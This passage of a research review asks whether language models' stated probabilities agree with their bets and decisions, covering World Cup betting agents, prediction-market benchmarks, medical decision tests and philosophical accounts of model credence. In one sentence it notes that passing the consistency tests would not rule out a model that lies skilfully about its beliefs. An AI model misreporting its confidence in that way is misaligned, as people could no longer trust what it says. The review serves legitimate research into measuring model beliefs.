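A forecaster who has said 30% and then learns that a large group says 45% should probably move up. If the model moves halfway, to about 38%, its Kelly bet on "No" falls from $34 to $17. Judged against the earlier 30%, this bet looks $17 too small, but only because the model has revised its estimate.

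This can't explain the worst results, though. A model that moves partway towards the price still bets on the same side, just less. Its stake is between zero and the original optimum, so it must be closer to that optimum than a bettor who stakes nothing. Most of the models were further away. (A model could reasonably move past the price if it thought that the crowd had separate evidence pointing in the same direction as its own, but this seems unlikely to happen often.)

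The price may be a bigger problem when combined with the rest of the prompt. A model that fully adopts the crowd's forecast has no reason to prefer either side, yet the prompt requires it to bet. The printed example for the Metaculus questions shows only a bet on "Yes", and a model with no preference might copy it. Its bets would then be consistent with each other but have little to do with its earlier answers.

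The prompt's description of the market also matters. Pal and colleagues write in their main text that they told the models the market was fair, but the prompt they print calls it inefficient. If a price matches the true odds, no bet on it has a positive expected profit, so a model that believes the market is fair in this sense should abandon its own estimate.

Researchers could separate these explanations by showing the price in both prompts, letting the model decline to bet, and asking for its probability again afterwards. Without those changes, the match rates probably understate how often the models bet in line with what they believed at the time. The results also may not hold for current models.

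### Four agents at the World Cup

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, ran four AI agents on all 104 matches of the tournament. About a day before each match, each agent searched the web. In a single reply, it then gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placed a virtual bet of up to $100, so it had the same information for both tasks. The researchers settled the bets at real bookmakers' odds.

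The agents could look up the odds before stating probabilities or placing bets, so late access to the odds can't explain a mismatch between the two. But each agent could calculate its stake from the probabilities it had just written, so agreement between them is weak evidence.

The agents made very similar forecasts. All four named the same most likely result in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for the first-named team had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's. Their bets were much less alike:

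| Agent | Matches it bet on | Average stake | Correlation of stake with confidence | Bets against the market's favorite | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 104 | $61 | 0.85 | 5% | +10.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | 0.54 | 14% | +3.7% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 55 | $27 | 0.53 | 36% | +8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | −0.20 | 58% | −18.1% |

Grok seems to have the closest fit between belief and action, but it mostly staked more on teams it thought were more likely to win. Ding and colleagues describe its staking as Kelly-like, although a Kelly bettor sizes its stakes by comparing its credence with the price, and the correlation between Grok's stakes and the difference between the two was only 0.13. Grok also bet on every match, even though an agent that agrees with the market has no reason to bet, particularly when the bookmaker's margin averages about 5%.

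Claude's negative correlation could come from consistent betting. Suppose an agent gives the favorite a 55% chance of winning and a draw a 28% chance. A ticket that pays $1 if the favorite wins costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 for a draw costs 26 cents. Only the draw ticket is worth buying, even though a draw is about half as likely. An agent that looks for bets like this will often stake money on outcomes in which it has low confidence. Ding and colleagues found that Claude staked more on unlikely outcomes that it considered good value.

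Claude's bets against the market's favorite returned −24%, which suggests that its probabilities were worse than the market's, not that it ignored its own probabilities when betting. The evidence is weak because there were only about 42 such bets. If each had a one in four chance of winning at fair odds and the stakes were equal, luck alone would typically change the overall return by about 27 percentage points.

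The other returns are also a poor guide to betting skill. Favorites won more often than their odds implied, so someone who bet $100 on the market's favorite in every match would have made 10%, almost the same return as Grok's.

### Trading on prediction markets

Several benchmarks have models trade on prediction markets such as Kalshi. These are useful for testing whether a model can make money but less useful for comparing its bets with its beliefs, because the researchers often control the size of the bet or the reasons for making it.

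In February 2026, *PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) gave seven models recent news and current prices from Polymarket, a large prediction market. For each event, a model could pick an outcome and state its confidence, or skip the event. The researchers discarded picks with a confidence below 60% and simulated a purchase for each of the rest, with a budget equal to the confidence multiplied by a fixed amount. With the standard amount of $10, every budget was between $6 and $10.

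Only two models made a profit, MiMo-V2-Flash with 17.6% and Gemini 3 Flash with 6.2%. The models never chose how much to bet, so the stakes are just their stated confidence converted to dollars. The budget also doesn't depend on the ticket's price. A 90% credence gets $9 whether the ticket costs 50 cents, a bargain, or 89 cents, barely worth buying. And if a model reports its confidence as the probability that the ticket will pay out, the 60% cutoff rules out every bet on an underdog, even a 10-cent ticket with a 30% chance of paying.

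*Prediction Arena* (2026) gave each of six models a Kalshi account with $10,000 of real money and let it research and trade every 15 to 45 minutes. All six lost money over 57 days, with returns between −16% and −31%, according to a review of the experiment by Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Forecasting*, 2026). The losses fell on whoever owned the money, and nothing in the setup made a model worse off for losing it.

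The *Prediction Arena* prompt suggested that the model could profit either by betting on an outcome and waiting for the event to be settled, or by trading on price movements and selling before then. A model using the second strategy might buy a "Yes" ticket without thinking it is underpriced. For example, a model that gives an event a 30% chance might buy a ticket at 40 cents because it expects other traders to push the price to 45. An observer would need to know which strategy the model was following to infer its credence from the purchase.

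Fees also make it harder to interpret a decision not to trade. The prompt in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which replays trading on Kalshi, lists a fee of 1.75 cents on a 50-cent ticket bought at the market price. If there are no other costs, a model should buy "Yes" only if its credence is above 51.75%, and "No" only if its credence is below 48.25%. If it doesn't trade, its credence might be anywhere in between. The prompt also includes advice not to put more than 20% of the account into one position, so a stake at that limit may reflect the advice more than the model's confidence.

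Credences are also harder to infer from bets when a model holds a portfolio. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), models divide their money among several markets, with "Yes" and "No" as separate assets in each. A small position in one market could mean that the model has little confidence in that position, or that it found a better one elsewhere.

### What else affects a stake

The rule for choosing stakes can greatly affect returns even when the beliefs are fixed. Wang, Wang and colleagues replayed archived forecasts from their own trading system under five sets of rules. Staking $10 on every bet that looked profitable lost 10.7%. Placing the same bets with the same total outlay, but staking more where the forecast differed more from the price, lost 55.5%. Their full system, which filtered out some of the bets and sized the rest with a cautious version of the Kelly criterion, made 15.9%.

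The forecasts were poor, with a Brier score of 0.329, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The largest disagreements were often the largest mistakes, which is why betting more on them was so costly. The sample was small, with 58 trades at most, and the winning system was the researchers' own, so the 15.9% is not strong evidence that their rules work. But the replay does show that a profit or loss reveals little about the underlying beliefs.

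A cautious version of the Kelly criterion stakes a quarter of the usual amount. Traders often use it because they know their probabilities may be wrong. If a bettor with a credence of 90% used it at even odds, they would stake 20% of their bankroll, and an observer who mistook this for a full Kelly bet would infer a credence of 60%.

The size of a model's bets also can't reveal much about its credences, however definite those are, if it habitually stakes almost the same amount on everything. In Todasco's experiment, Qwen began one run by staking a single coin on every prediction, though it probably wasn't equally confident in all 150. It soon switched to much larger bets. At the World Cup, Gemini's average stake was $84, close to the $100 maximum, which Ding and colleagues describe as a habit of betting near the limit.

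A model's attitude to gambling can also affect its bets, and researchers try to manage it through their prompts. Ding and colleagues told their agents that the money was virtual and that they shouldn't refuse to take part. Pal and colleagues told theirs that the exercise was for research. These instructions make refusals less common, but a model that has agreed to bet may still prefer small stakes. ChatGPT staked less than a third as much per bet as Gemini and skipped almost half the matches, despite making similar forecasts. This could reflect reluctance to gamble, ordinary risk aversion, or a judgment that most of the odds were bad, and we can't tell which from the stakes alone.

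How much the agents defer to the market is also difficult to measure from what they write. Claude mentioned the market or its odds in every World Cup forecast and then usually bet against the favorite. Gemini mentioned them in only 12% of its forecasts, but its probabilities were very close to the market's. It may have used the odds without mentioning them, or reached similar numbers from the same news about the teams.

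Many of these problems come from letting the model choose its stake or trade against a market. An experimenter can avoid them by fixing what the model wins and loses and asking only whether it accepts the bet. Smolin and Wilder used decisions with fixed payoffs and found that stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the beliefs behind models' choices, especially for the most capable models.

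## Experiments that compare stated probabilities with decisions on the same case

To compare the two methods fairly, researchers can show a model the same case twice, asking for a probability one time and a decision the other. Yamin and colleagues did this with medical cases, such as a man aged 50 to 69 who is in hospital and has an abnormal heart tracing. In one conversation, the model gives the probability that the man has structural heart disease. In another, it reads the same description and says whether it can make a decision, and what it would decide if it had to. The researchers classify its answers as a diagnosis, an all-clear or a deferral.

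Separate conversations keep the model from fitting its decision to the number it has just written. They also let the researchers repeat a question to estimate how often a model would diagnose a given patient, so the researchers don't have to rely on one choice. The researchers used 200 cases for each medical task and asked every question five times.

The decision prompt doesn't specify how bad a missed diagnosis or a false alarm would be, so there is no fixed probability above which the model should diagnose. If the model diagnoses a condition after stating a 30% probability for it, that could reflect carelessness or a strong preference for avoiding missed diagnoses. Yamin and colleagues therefore look for two patterns that should hold whatever the model's preferences are.

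### Two tests that allow any preferences

Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, then diagnoses 40 of them and clears the other 60. If the 30% reflects all the information the model has about these patients' chances, its reasons for treating them differently are unrelated to who is ill, and the disease should be equally common in both groups. But if 20 of the 40 diagnosed patients are ill and only 10 of the 60 cleared patients are, the decisions contain information that the stated probability left out. Yamin and colleagues call a stated belief sufficient if the decision adds no such information.

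Sufficiency doesn't depend on how the model weighs errors. A cautious model would diagnose more of the 100 patients than a relaxed one, but neither could pick out the ones who are ill if all 100 looked equally likely to be ill. Risk aversion and some randomness in the choices don't change this. The stated 30% doesn't have to be accurate either. If 60 of the 100 patients were ill, the model would be badly calibrated, but its stated belief could still be sufficient.

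Preferences that vary from patient to patient can confound the comparison. A model might diagnose older patients more readily because it thinks a missed diagnosis is worse for them. If older patients are also ill more often than the model's stated probabilities suggest, its decisions will predict illness even though it reported its beliefs honestly. Yamin and colleagues assume there are no such preferences, arguing that an observer couldn't distinguish them from beliefs.

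The other pattern is monotonicity, which means that choices move in one direction as the stated probability rises. With only two options, diagnoses should become more common. Deferral complicates this, because a model might defer more often as it begins to suspect illness and then less often as it becomes convinced. The researchers therefore give each decision a value between 0 and 1 for how much better it looks if the patient is ill, for example 0 for an all-clear, 1 for a diagnosis and something in between for a deferral. They sort the cases into five groups by stated probability and average the values in each group. A program then searches for the values that make the smallest rise from one group to the next as large as possible. If a model never deferred and diagnosed 10 percentage points more patients in each successive group, the smallest rise would be 0.1. If the smallest rise is negative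 even with the best values, no preferences of this kind could explain the choices.

A model that stated random probabilities and made random decisions would have sufficient beliefs, since its decisions would carry no information about who is ill, but its choices wouldn't follow its probabilities, so both tests are needed. Yamin and colleagues also prove that a model passes both exactly when a roughly rational agent who really believed the stated probabilities could have produced the same data. Passing doesn't prove that the model believes those probabilities, because a skilled enough liar could also produce that data.

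### Results on four medical tasks

The tasks covered structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The researchers drew the heart and diabetes cases from real health records, and the other two sets from probability models built by a pediatric specialist. None of the language models had fully sufficient beliefs on any task.

Yamin and colleagues measured how large the failures were by training one program to predict illness from the stated probability alone and another to predict it from both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error. For the 100 imaginary patients above, the reduction would be about 13%. The last column gives the average of the smallest rise between groups.

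| Model | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average | Smallest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% | 0.112 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% | 0.074 |

On average, the decisions of the three stronger models added only about 5 or 6% to what their stated probabilities already showed, while Llama's added three times as much. The amounts varied widely between tasks, and on heart disease DeepSeek's decisions added more than Llama's did.

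The near-zero figures for diabetes aren't clearly a success either. The choices barely changed with the stated probabilities, and the average smallest rise was only 0.010. A model that made the same decision about nearly every patient would produce both results, because decisions that hardly vary can add little information.

Choices clearly moved in one direction in nine of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six others, the smallest rise was too close to zero to tell whether they did. In the remaining one, Llama's decisions about fever moved slightly in the wrong direction. Llama still had a higher average than either version of GPT-5, so the ranking of the models depends on the test.

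Stated probabilities may miss some of the information in decisions because the two are elicited in separate conversations. When the researchers repeated the probability question, a model's answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. Suppose a model usually gives a patient a 40% chance of disease, but writes 30% in one conversation and bases its decision on 40% in the other. The decision then adds information because it is a second reading of the model's belief, even though the model concealed nothing when it wrote 30%.

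The decisions were also quite similar to probability judgments, because the prompt asked whether the patient was "likely" to have the condition and the answer had no consequences. Agreement between 70% and "likely" is less impressive than agreement between 70% and a decision that weighs one harm against another.

The study also tested whether models change their stated probabilities when told that these will be scored by squared error, a proper scoring rule. For the stronger models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this made about as much difference as asking the same question again. Llama's answers moved by about 22 points, roughly twice its usual variation, but there is no sign that they improved.

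These models also gave incoherent probabilities, and the ones whose decisions most closely matched their stated probabilities weren't consistently the most coherent.

### Working backwards to the model's preferences

If we accept a model's stated probabilities as its credences, we can use its decisions to estimate how much weight it gives to different outcomes. A model that switches from clearing patients to diagnosing them when its stated probability of disease reaches 25% is acting as though a missed case were three times as bad as a false alarm. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates these weights for the same four models and tasks. It assumes that a model usually chooses the option with the lowest expected loss, and looks for the relative losses from missed cases, false alarms and deferrals that best explain the model's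 decisions.

The models were fairly consistent by this measure, though far from perfectly so. But all of them did poorly at describing the costs that their own decisions implied and at adopting costs given in the prompt.

The second failure is a serious problem for bets, because a bet asks the model to adopt the payoffs in the prompt. Suppose a prompt makes both errors equally bad, but the model still treats missed cases as three times as bad as false alarms. It will act whenever its credence is above 25%, but an observer who trusts the prompt will conclude that its credence is above 50%. To infer credences from a bet, the observer needs to know whether the model uses the payoffs it was given.

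### One hidden belief behind sixteen answers

To test whether a model's stated probabilities and decisions reflect the same degree of belief, Smolin and Wilder asked it many questions about each case. They treat every answer, whether a stated probability of 60% or a refused bet, as an imperfect reading of a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. Whether anything inside the model corresponds to z is a separate question. If they are right that all the answers reflect z, someone who estimates z from some of the answers should be able to predict the others.

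They used 500 cases from each of three domains:

- Medicine. The model reads a short profile, such as that of a 70-year-old man with no diabetes or high blood pressure, and considers whether he has chronic kidney disease. The profiles come from an American national health survey.
- Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. The model reads everything that one player has seen and considers whether another player, say Jamie, is a werewolf.
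- Social science. The model reads about a survey experiment with two versions and predicts which one produced the higher average answer. In one of them, people read either about a rising stock market or about a ranking of phone networks, and then said whether blue-collar workers were better or worse off than a year before.

For each case, a model answered 16 questions in separate conversations. It gave a probability for one, a category for two, and a decision for the other 13, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate Jamie. The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, to GPT-5.6 Terra from OpenAI.

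Smolin and Wilder assume that each decision has its own threshold t, the value of z at which the model acts half the time, and its own steepness β. The odds that the model acts are

[ z/(1 − z) ÷ t/(1 − t) ]^β.

In the two-to-one bet from the start, the threshold is one third. If the model's hidden belief is 0.6, the expression in brackets is 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 3. When β is 1, the odds of accepting are three to one, so the model refuses a quarter of the time. When β is 4, the odds are 81 to one and it almost never refuses. We therefore learn little from one refusal by an erratic model (low β), but a refusal would be surprising from a model with a steep response (high β).

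The scale of z comes from the stated probabilities, so a hidden belief of 0.6 is defined as one for which the model writes 60% on average. The study therefore can't show that a model's stated probabilities are all too high compared with some truer belief. If they are too high for the model's decisions, the threshold will appear in the wrong place.

The researchers estimated the thresholds and the steepness on four fifths of the cases and tested the predictions on the rest. They used z estimated from the three probability questions to predict all 13 decisions, and z estimated from the decisions to predict the three probability answers.

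For the most capable models, the predictions ordered between 80 and 95% of pairs of cases correctly, where guessing would get 50%. They also explained roughly 60 to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict. They still tended to be more likely to act as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy. The most capable models came closer to acting whenever z passed a threshold.

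Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one, and allowing more complicated relationships between the hidden number and the answers. Neither change detectably improved the predictions. This is some evidence against the idea that a model has one belief for answering questions and another for making decisions, at least on these tasks.

### How much a single stated probability shows

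Asking 16 questions about every case would be tedious, so it is useful to know how informative the stated probability is on its own. Smolin and Wilder compared predictions based only on the stated probability with predictions based on all the other available answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of the other answers.

This percentage measures improvement over guessing, not the share of stated probabilities that matched the model's decisions. If all the other answers ordered 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone ordered 87%, the stated probability would account for 37 of the 40 points above the 50% expected from guessing, or about 93%. For weaker models, the stated probability predicted decisions considerably less well, and the decisions also had less of a pattern to predict.

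Smolin and Wilder's study supports the suspicion that noise explains part of Yamin and colleagues' results. They ran a similar sufficiency test, but used the belief inferred from all 16 answers instead of one stated number. For highly capable models, the decisions then added very little information about what was true. The average violation was below 5%, but this scale differs from the one in the table above, so the percentages aren't directly comparable.

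They also measured where the noise comes from. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, without telling them to settle on a number, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing.

A model may not reach the same view of a patient in two separate conversations. If a probability from one disagrees with a decision from the other, the cause could be the separate reasoning or the different type of question. When all 16 questions followed the same piece of reasoning, the answers generally predicted each other better, sometimes by a lot. This suggests that a researcher can compare the two methods better by letting the model reason once, copying the conversation, and asking for a probability in one copy and a decision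 in the other. Both answers then start from the same reasoning, but the model can't fit its decision to the number it wrote in the other copy.

### The same payoffs as a rule, a bet and a cost

Twelve of the 13 decisions came in sets of three. Each set presented one decision problem in three formats, using a number r that was 2, 4, 9 or 19.

- As a rule, the prompt tells the model to act if the probability is at least 1/(r + 1).
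- As a bet, the model wins r points if the event happens and loses one point if it doesn't.
- As a cost, the prompt says that missing the event is r times as bad as a false alarm.

With r = 4, for instance, the model may be told to screen a patient if the chance of kidney disease is at least 20%, offered a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise, or told that a missed case is four times as bad as an unnecessary test. The bet and the harm ratio both give a break-even probability of 1/(r + 1), so anyone who maximizes expected points should make the same choice in all three formats.

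This design removes a major difficulty in comparing bets with beliefs. If a model follows the 20% rule but refuses the matching bet, a strange view of the patient can't explain the difference, because that view would affect both decisions. The difference must come from the format or from noise, and averaging over hundreds of cases removes most of the noise.

Smolin and Wilder show estimated thresholds for three of their models. GPT-5.6 Terra's were closest to the instructed thresholds, followed by Qwen3 32B's and then Gemma 3 4B's. The weaker models' thresholds also varied with the format of the same problem and were often highest for bets. These differences were largely absent in the strongest models.

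The higher betting thresholds have several possible explanations, which the four values of r could help to separate. A model that weights a lost point twice as heavily as a gained one should accept the 2-point bet only when its probability is above 50%, but the 19-point bet when it is above about 10%. A model that ignores the payoffs and bets on any outcome it rates as more likely than not would have a threshold of about 50% for both. A model that has learned to discourage gambling might refuse many bets even at very high probabilities.

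Some bets don't reveal a model's credence because the model misunderstands them. Pawitan and Holmes asked models for fair betting odds on their answers to questions about what caused what. GPT-4o gave odds of 1:1 for 55% of its answers, and for 81% when the question was shorter. Odds of 1:1 mean a 50% chance, but the model was right 67% of the time and claimed at least 95% confidence in 40% of its answers, so it apparently didn't understand the question about odds. Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by listing the points for each outcome and leaving out the word "odds".

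Because the formats were matched, the researchers could also estimate how a model responds to thresholds in two of the three formats and then predict its choices in the third. They did the same with domains, for example predicting medical decisions from those in Werewolf and social science. For the most capable models, the predictions remained very accurate even when both the format and the domain were new, explaining around 60 to 80% of the variation. They were considerably less accurate for the weaker models. An observer could therefore predict one of the best models' bets without having seen it bet, but would need to study a weak model's betting separately.

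Every bet offered at least two points for one, so none of the thresholds was above one third. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would correctly turn down a bad bet on an event to which it assigns a high probability.

### Training models to act on their stated probabilities

In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) included bets of that kind. They asked whether small models, which an organization can run cheaply on its own computers, can learn to turn a probability into the right decision.

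One experiment used 200 case descriptions written from 20 public datasets, on topics such as loan defaults, hospital readmissions, machine failures and spam. One case describes a 27-year-old student who has passed none of nine courses. In one version, unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so the model should offer support if the probability of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. Other payoffs put the threshold at about 17, 50, 83 and 91%.

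Each set of payoffs appeared in eight framings. In six of them, the model had to decide whether to intervene, buy insurance, place a bet, buy a contract, take a flat fee instead of one that depends on the outcome, or sell an asset now instead of holding out for more. The other two gave only the relative sizes of the costs or rewards. The prompt never included the threshold.

The researchers first asked for the probability alone, five times, and averaged the answers. Then, in a new conversation, they presented the decision and asked the model for both a probability and a choice. This separates two failures that can lead to the same choice. If a model first said 60% but says 5% after seeing the downsides of supporting the student, its belief has shifted. If it says 60% again but withholds support, it has made a decision error. The researchers judged the choice only against the probability in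 the same reply, so a model whose belief has shifted can still choose consistently with its new belief.

Before training, the six models (from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, with roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters) did badly on both. When they answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just written. This was often no better than ignoring the payoffs and acting whenever the stated probability was above 50%. A model that did that would be wrong about 30% of the time if its probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

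Their beliefs also shifted when the payoffs appeared, even though nothing about the student had changed. The shift was roughly 16 to 24 percentage points after adjusting for random variation between answers. This is a direct problem for using bets to elicit credences, because offering a bet can change the credence it is supposed to measure.

Reasoning improved decisions a lot, but only in the larger models. When the researchers told the models to work out the expected value of each option, the decision error of Gemma 12B and the two larger Qwen models fell to 5–8%. The smaller models still went wrong in 15–50% of cases. Reasoning didn't reliably stop the models' beliefs from shifting.

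The researchers trained each model on examples in which the right answer was the model's own earlier probability and the decision that followed from it. They never used the real outcomes, so a model that had been wrong about the student would learn to repeat its mistaken probability and act on it. One version of the training used short answers, and the other used written reasoning that carried the probability through the calculation.

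Training on short answers reduced the decision error of every model. To test whether the models had learned a general method, the researchers left five datasets and some of the framings out of the training. For five of the six models, the error rate on new subjects was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. New framings were much harder. When training excluded both members of a related pair, such as betting and trading, the error on those framings was still 16 to 43%. It was lower when training included a similar framing.

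Models trained to reason made the best decisions overall. The three stronger ones contradicted their own probabilities in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar framings. But with new types of framing, three of the six models did worse than they had before training, when the researchers only asked them to reason. They seem to have learned to handle certain descriptions of payoffs better than they learned the underlying rule.

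Belief shifts followed the opposite pattern. Training on short answers reduced them to between 2 and 12 points. New framings added at most 2 points, but new subjects made the shifts two or three times as large. So a model could keep its probability steady when given an unfamiliar bet but apply the payoffs wrongly, or shift its probability on an unfamiliar subject but still apply the payoffs correctly.

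The researchers also tested what models do when a cost is missing. They replaced the sentence about one or both costs with an irrelevant one of similar length, such as that the intervention takes about 45 minutes. Without both costs, the probability doesn't determine the decision. Before training, models that answered without reasoning correctly identified what was missing, or that nothing was, only 11 to 43% of the time. After training, five of the six did so at least 93% of the time.

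Training also improved the models' decisions on the complete cases, but they still got 12 to 27% of these wrong. Four of the six models had done better than that before training, when the researchers told them to reason. The researchers got better results by dividing the work between two models. One trained model checked whether the costs were given and passed complete cases to another trained only to make decisions. The combination gave the right response in 88 to 99% of cases for five of the six models.

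After this training, a model's bet is weak evidence of what it believes, because the model has learned to calculate the bet from the probability it writes. We would have to compare the probability with outcomes to find out whether it is accurate, and the training did not include that comparison.

### Why other studies found more disagreement

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues found that models often bet in the opposite direction from the one their stated probabilities implied, while Smolin and Wilder could predict the best models' bets very well. At least three differences between the studies could explain the different results.

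The most obvious explanation is that Smolin and Wilder's best models are newer and stronger. Their study is good evidence that this matters, because all nine models answered the same questions and the stronger ones were more consistent. But age alone isn't the explanation, because the small models that Yamin and colleagues trained were also recent, and they contradicted themselves constantly before training.

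The studies also gave models different tasks. Pal and colleagues showed a market price only when it was time to bet, and let the model choose its stake. The matched experiments showed no market price, and the model could only accept or refuse fixed payoffs. Seeing a price can be a good reason for a model to revise its probability between the two questions. But small models still failed without one, so the price can't be the only source of disagreement.

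The third difference is the standard of agreement. Pal and colleagues checked whether each bet was the right one given the stated probability. Smolin and Wilder mostly checked whether a bet was predictable from the other answers, after estimating a separate threshold for every question. Suppose a model accepts the two-to-one bet only when its credence is at least 60%. Its bets are perfectly predictable, and they rise with its stated probability, as they should. But it refuses the bet at a stated 40, 50 or 55%, when it should accept. Smolin and Wilder would find a coherent belief in this model, whereas Pal and colleagues would count each of those refusals as a mistake.

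Both descriptions would be right. Smolin and Wilder suggest something like this for weaker models: a model can have degrees of belief that guide all its actions without holding them as probabilities that it applies to the payoffs. The looser standard seems to matter less for the strongest models, since GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were both predictable and close to correct.

The difference in capability looks like the best-supported explanation, and the market price probably made Pal and colleagues' results look worse. But the four studies that find substantial consistency or produce it by training aren't fully independent, because Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, is an author of all of them. They also cover only yes-or-no events with simple payoffs, and none lets a model choose how much to stake. *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* let models choose their stakes,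 but only at even odds and without a stated probability to compare with the stake. A strong model that correctly accepts and refuses bets at fixed payoffs might still choose stakes that don't fit its credences.

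## Whether a stated probability reports anything inside the model

Smolin and Wilder could predict most of the best models' answers from a single inferred belief. But good predictions don't show that anything inside the model functions as that belief. An observer can also predict a thermostat quite well by supposing that it believes the room is cold. When a model writes "70%", the number might express an internal state that also guides its decisions, or it might just be the sort of number that people write after such a question. Philosophers disagree about what would settle this, and experimenters have begun to study the models' internal states.

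### Four accounts of a model's credence

Keeling and Street argue that researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to models, and their evidence is how researchers talk. The sentence "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*" is about confidence in a fact about a film, so it can't be shorthand for a prediction about the next token. Reading it as shorthand for a useful number that researchers can get a model to produce doesn't fit their concerns either. Many of these researchers want honest models and worry about models that only imitate a calibrated person, a worry that makes no sense unless the model's own confidence is something more than the numbers it writes.

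Keeling and Street don't think anyone has shown that language models have credences. The best argument that they do would be that credences explain what models can do, such as finding their way around a simulated environment from text descriptions, but learned patterns in language might explain this too. Programs can also tell true sentences from false ones better than chance by reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. Keeling and Street reply that this would also be possible if the model had desires about the sentences and those desires happened to correlate with the facts.

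Keeling and Street object that a model picks its stated probability partly by chance, so no single answer can be a direct readout of a credence. This standard seems too strict, since a thermometer with a small random error still measures temperature. They accept that a hundred answers clustered around 95% would be better evidence than one, but they find no mechanism that would make the answers cluster around the model's credence.

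Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, avoid the need for a mechanism by defining a model's credence in terms of its answers. Ask the model whether p is the case. Let as(p) be the total probability it gives to ways of agreeing, from "yes" to "I couldn't agree more", and ds(p) the total for ways of disagreeing. Then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

This is a normalized token probability, but here it is what a credence is, not just a way to estimate one.

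On their view, a model can have such a number without having beliefs. A false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. If developers train a model only to predict text, its internal picture of the world can be false and still do its job, as long as it predicts the text well. Training that rewards truthful answers gives the internal states a further job, and they may then count as beliefs. (Human raters can only reward what they take to be true. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that a similar problem arises for human perception, which may only show us how things appear.)

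The definition has trouble with hedged answers. Suppose a model gives 10% to "yes", 2% to "no" and 88% to "probably". Its credence comes out at 0.10/0.12, or 83%, which leaves out "probably", the answer it is most likely to give. Keeling and Street reject the same formula for this reason. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged answers deliberately. They read "I am quite sure that p" as assent to p plus a comment on the speaker's own state, and they want to check separately whether that comment fits the credence.

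Wagner and Abend's biased coin is a harder case, because a model trained to give the best answer would nearly always say "yes" when asked whether the coin will land heads. The definition then assigns the model a credence near 1 in heads, although the model might correctly write 60% if asked for the probability. Hofweber and colleagues would have to say that the model has misdescribed its credence, even though 60% is the number it should bet on. They also limit the definition to what they call revealed belief, because it doesn't work for a model that lies.

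Interpretationists look at how well a credence predicts the model's behavior as a whole. Smolin and Wilder quote Goldstein and Lederman (2025), who hold that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. The coin is no problem for this view, since a credence of 60% predicts both the "yes" and the bets. One worry is that an observer can make beliefs fit almost any behavior. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a single number could encode anything if the rules connecting it to the answers were complicated enough, so they allowed only simple rules and tested them on new cases.

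Role play is harder for interpretationists. If a model plays a doctor who is sure of everything, the doctor's beliefs may predict the model's answers very well. An interpretationist can reply that these beliefs stop predicting anything once the prompt changes, or can accept them as beliefs and ask who holds them. Smolin and Wilder mention proposals that assign beliefs to the underlying model, to a single running copy of it, or to a persona. Either way, a model's credence depends on which conversations the observer attributes to the same believer.

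In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) doubt that behavior is enough. They share the worry that a model has no real stake in bets or scoring rules, but point out that researchers can read and alter everything inside it. They propose looking there for a representation of truth that meets four standards. It should be accurate on questions whose answers the model ought to know, coherent across logically related sentences, and uniform, so that the same method of reading it works for the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. The model must also use it when producing text.

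Accuracy alone doesn't show that a representation inside a model tracks truth. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained a probe, a small program that reads a model's activations, to tell true sentences from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein tried the method on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, so the probe had probably found something other than truth. Requiring coherence as well doesn't solve the problem, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" could be both fairly coherent and accurate on well-known facts.

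Herrmann and Levinstein require a model's beliefs to be accurate, but only on easy questions, much as someone trying to understand an unknown language would start with whether it is raining. One objection is that beliefs can be reasonable but false, as they would be in a model trained on a library of careful lies. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that reasonableness is much harder to test, and that true beliefs are what would explain a model's success. Starting with easy questions is sensible, but researchers must then trust a method they have checked on settled facts when they apply it to disputed questions, such as whether humans have free will.

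### Whether confidence causes a model to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's confidence causes it to answer a question or abstain, which is close to the standard of use.

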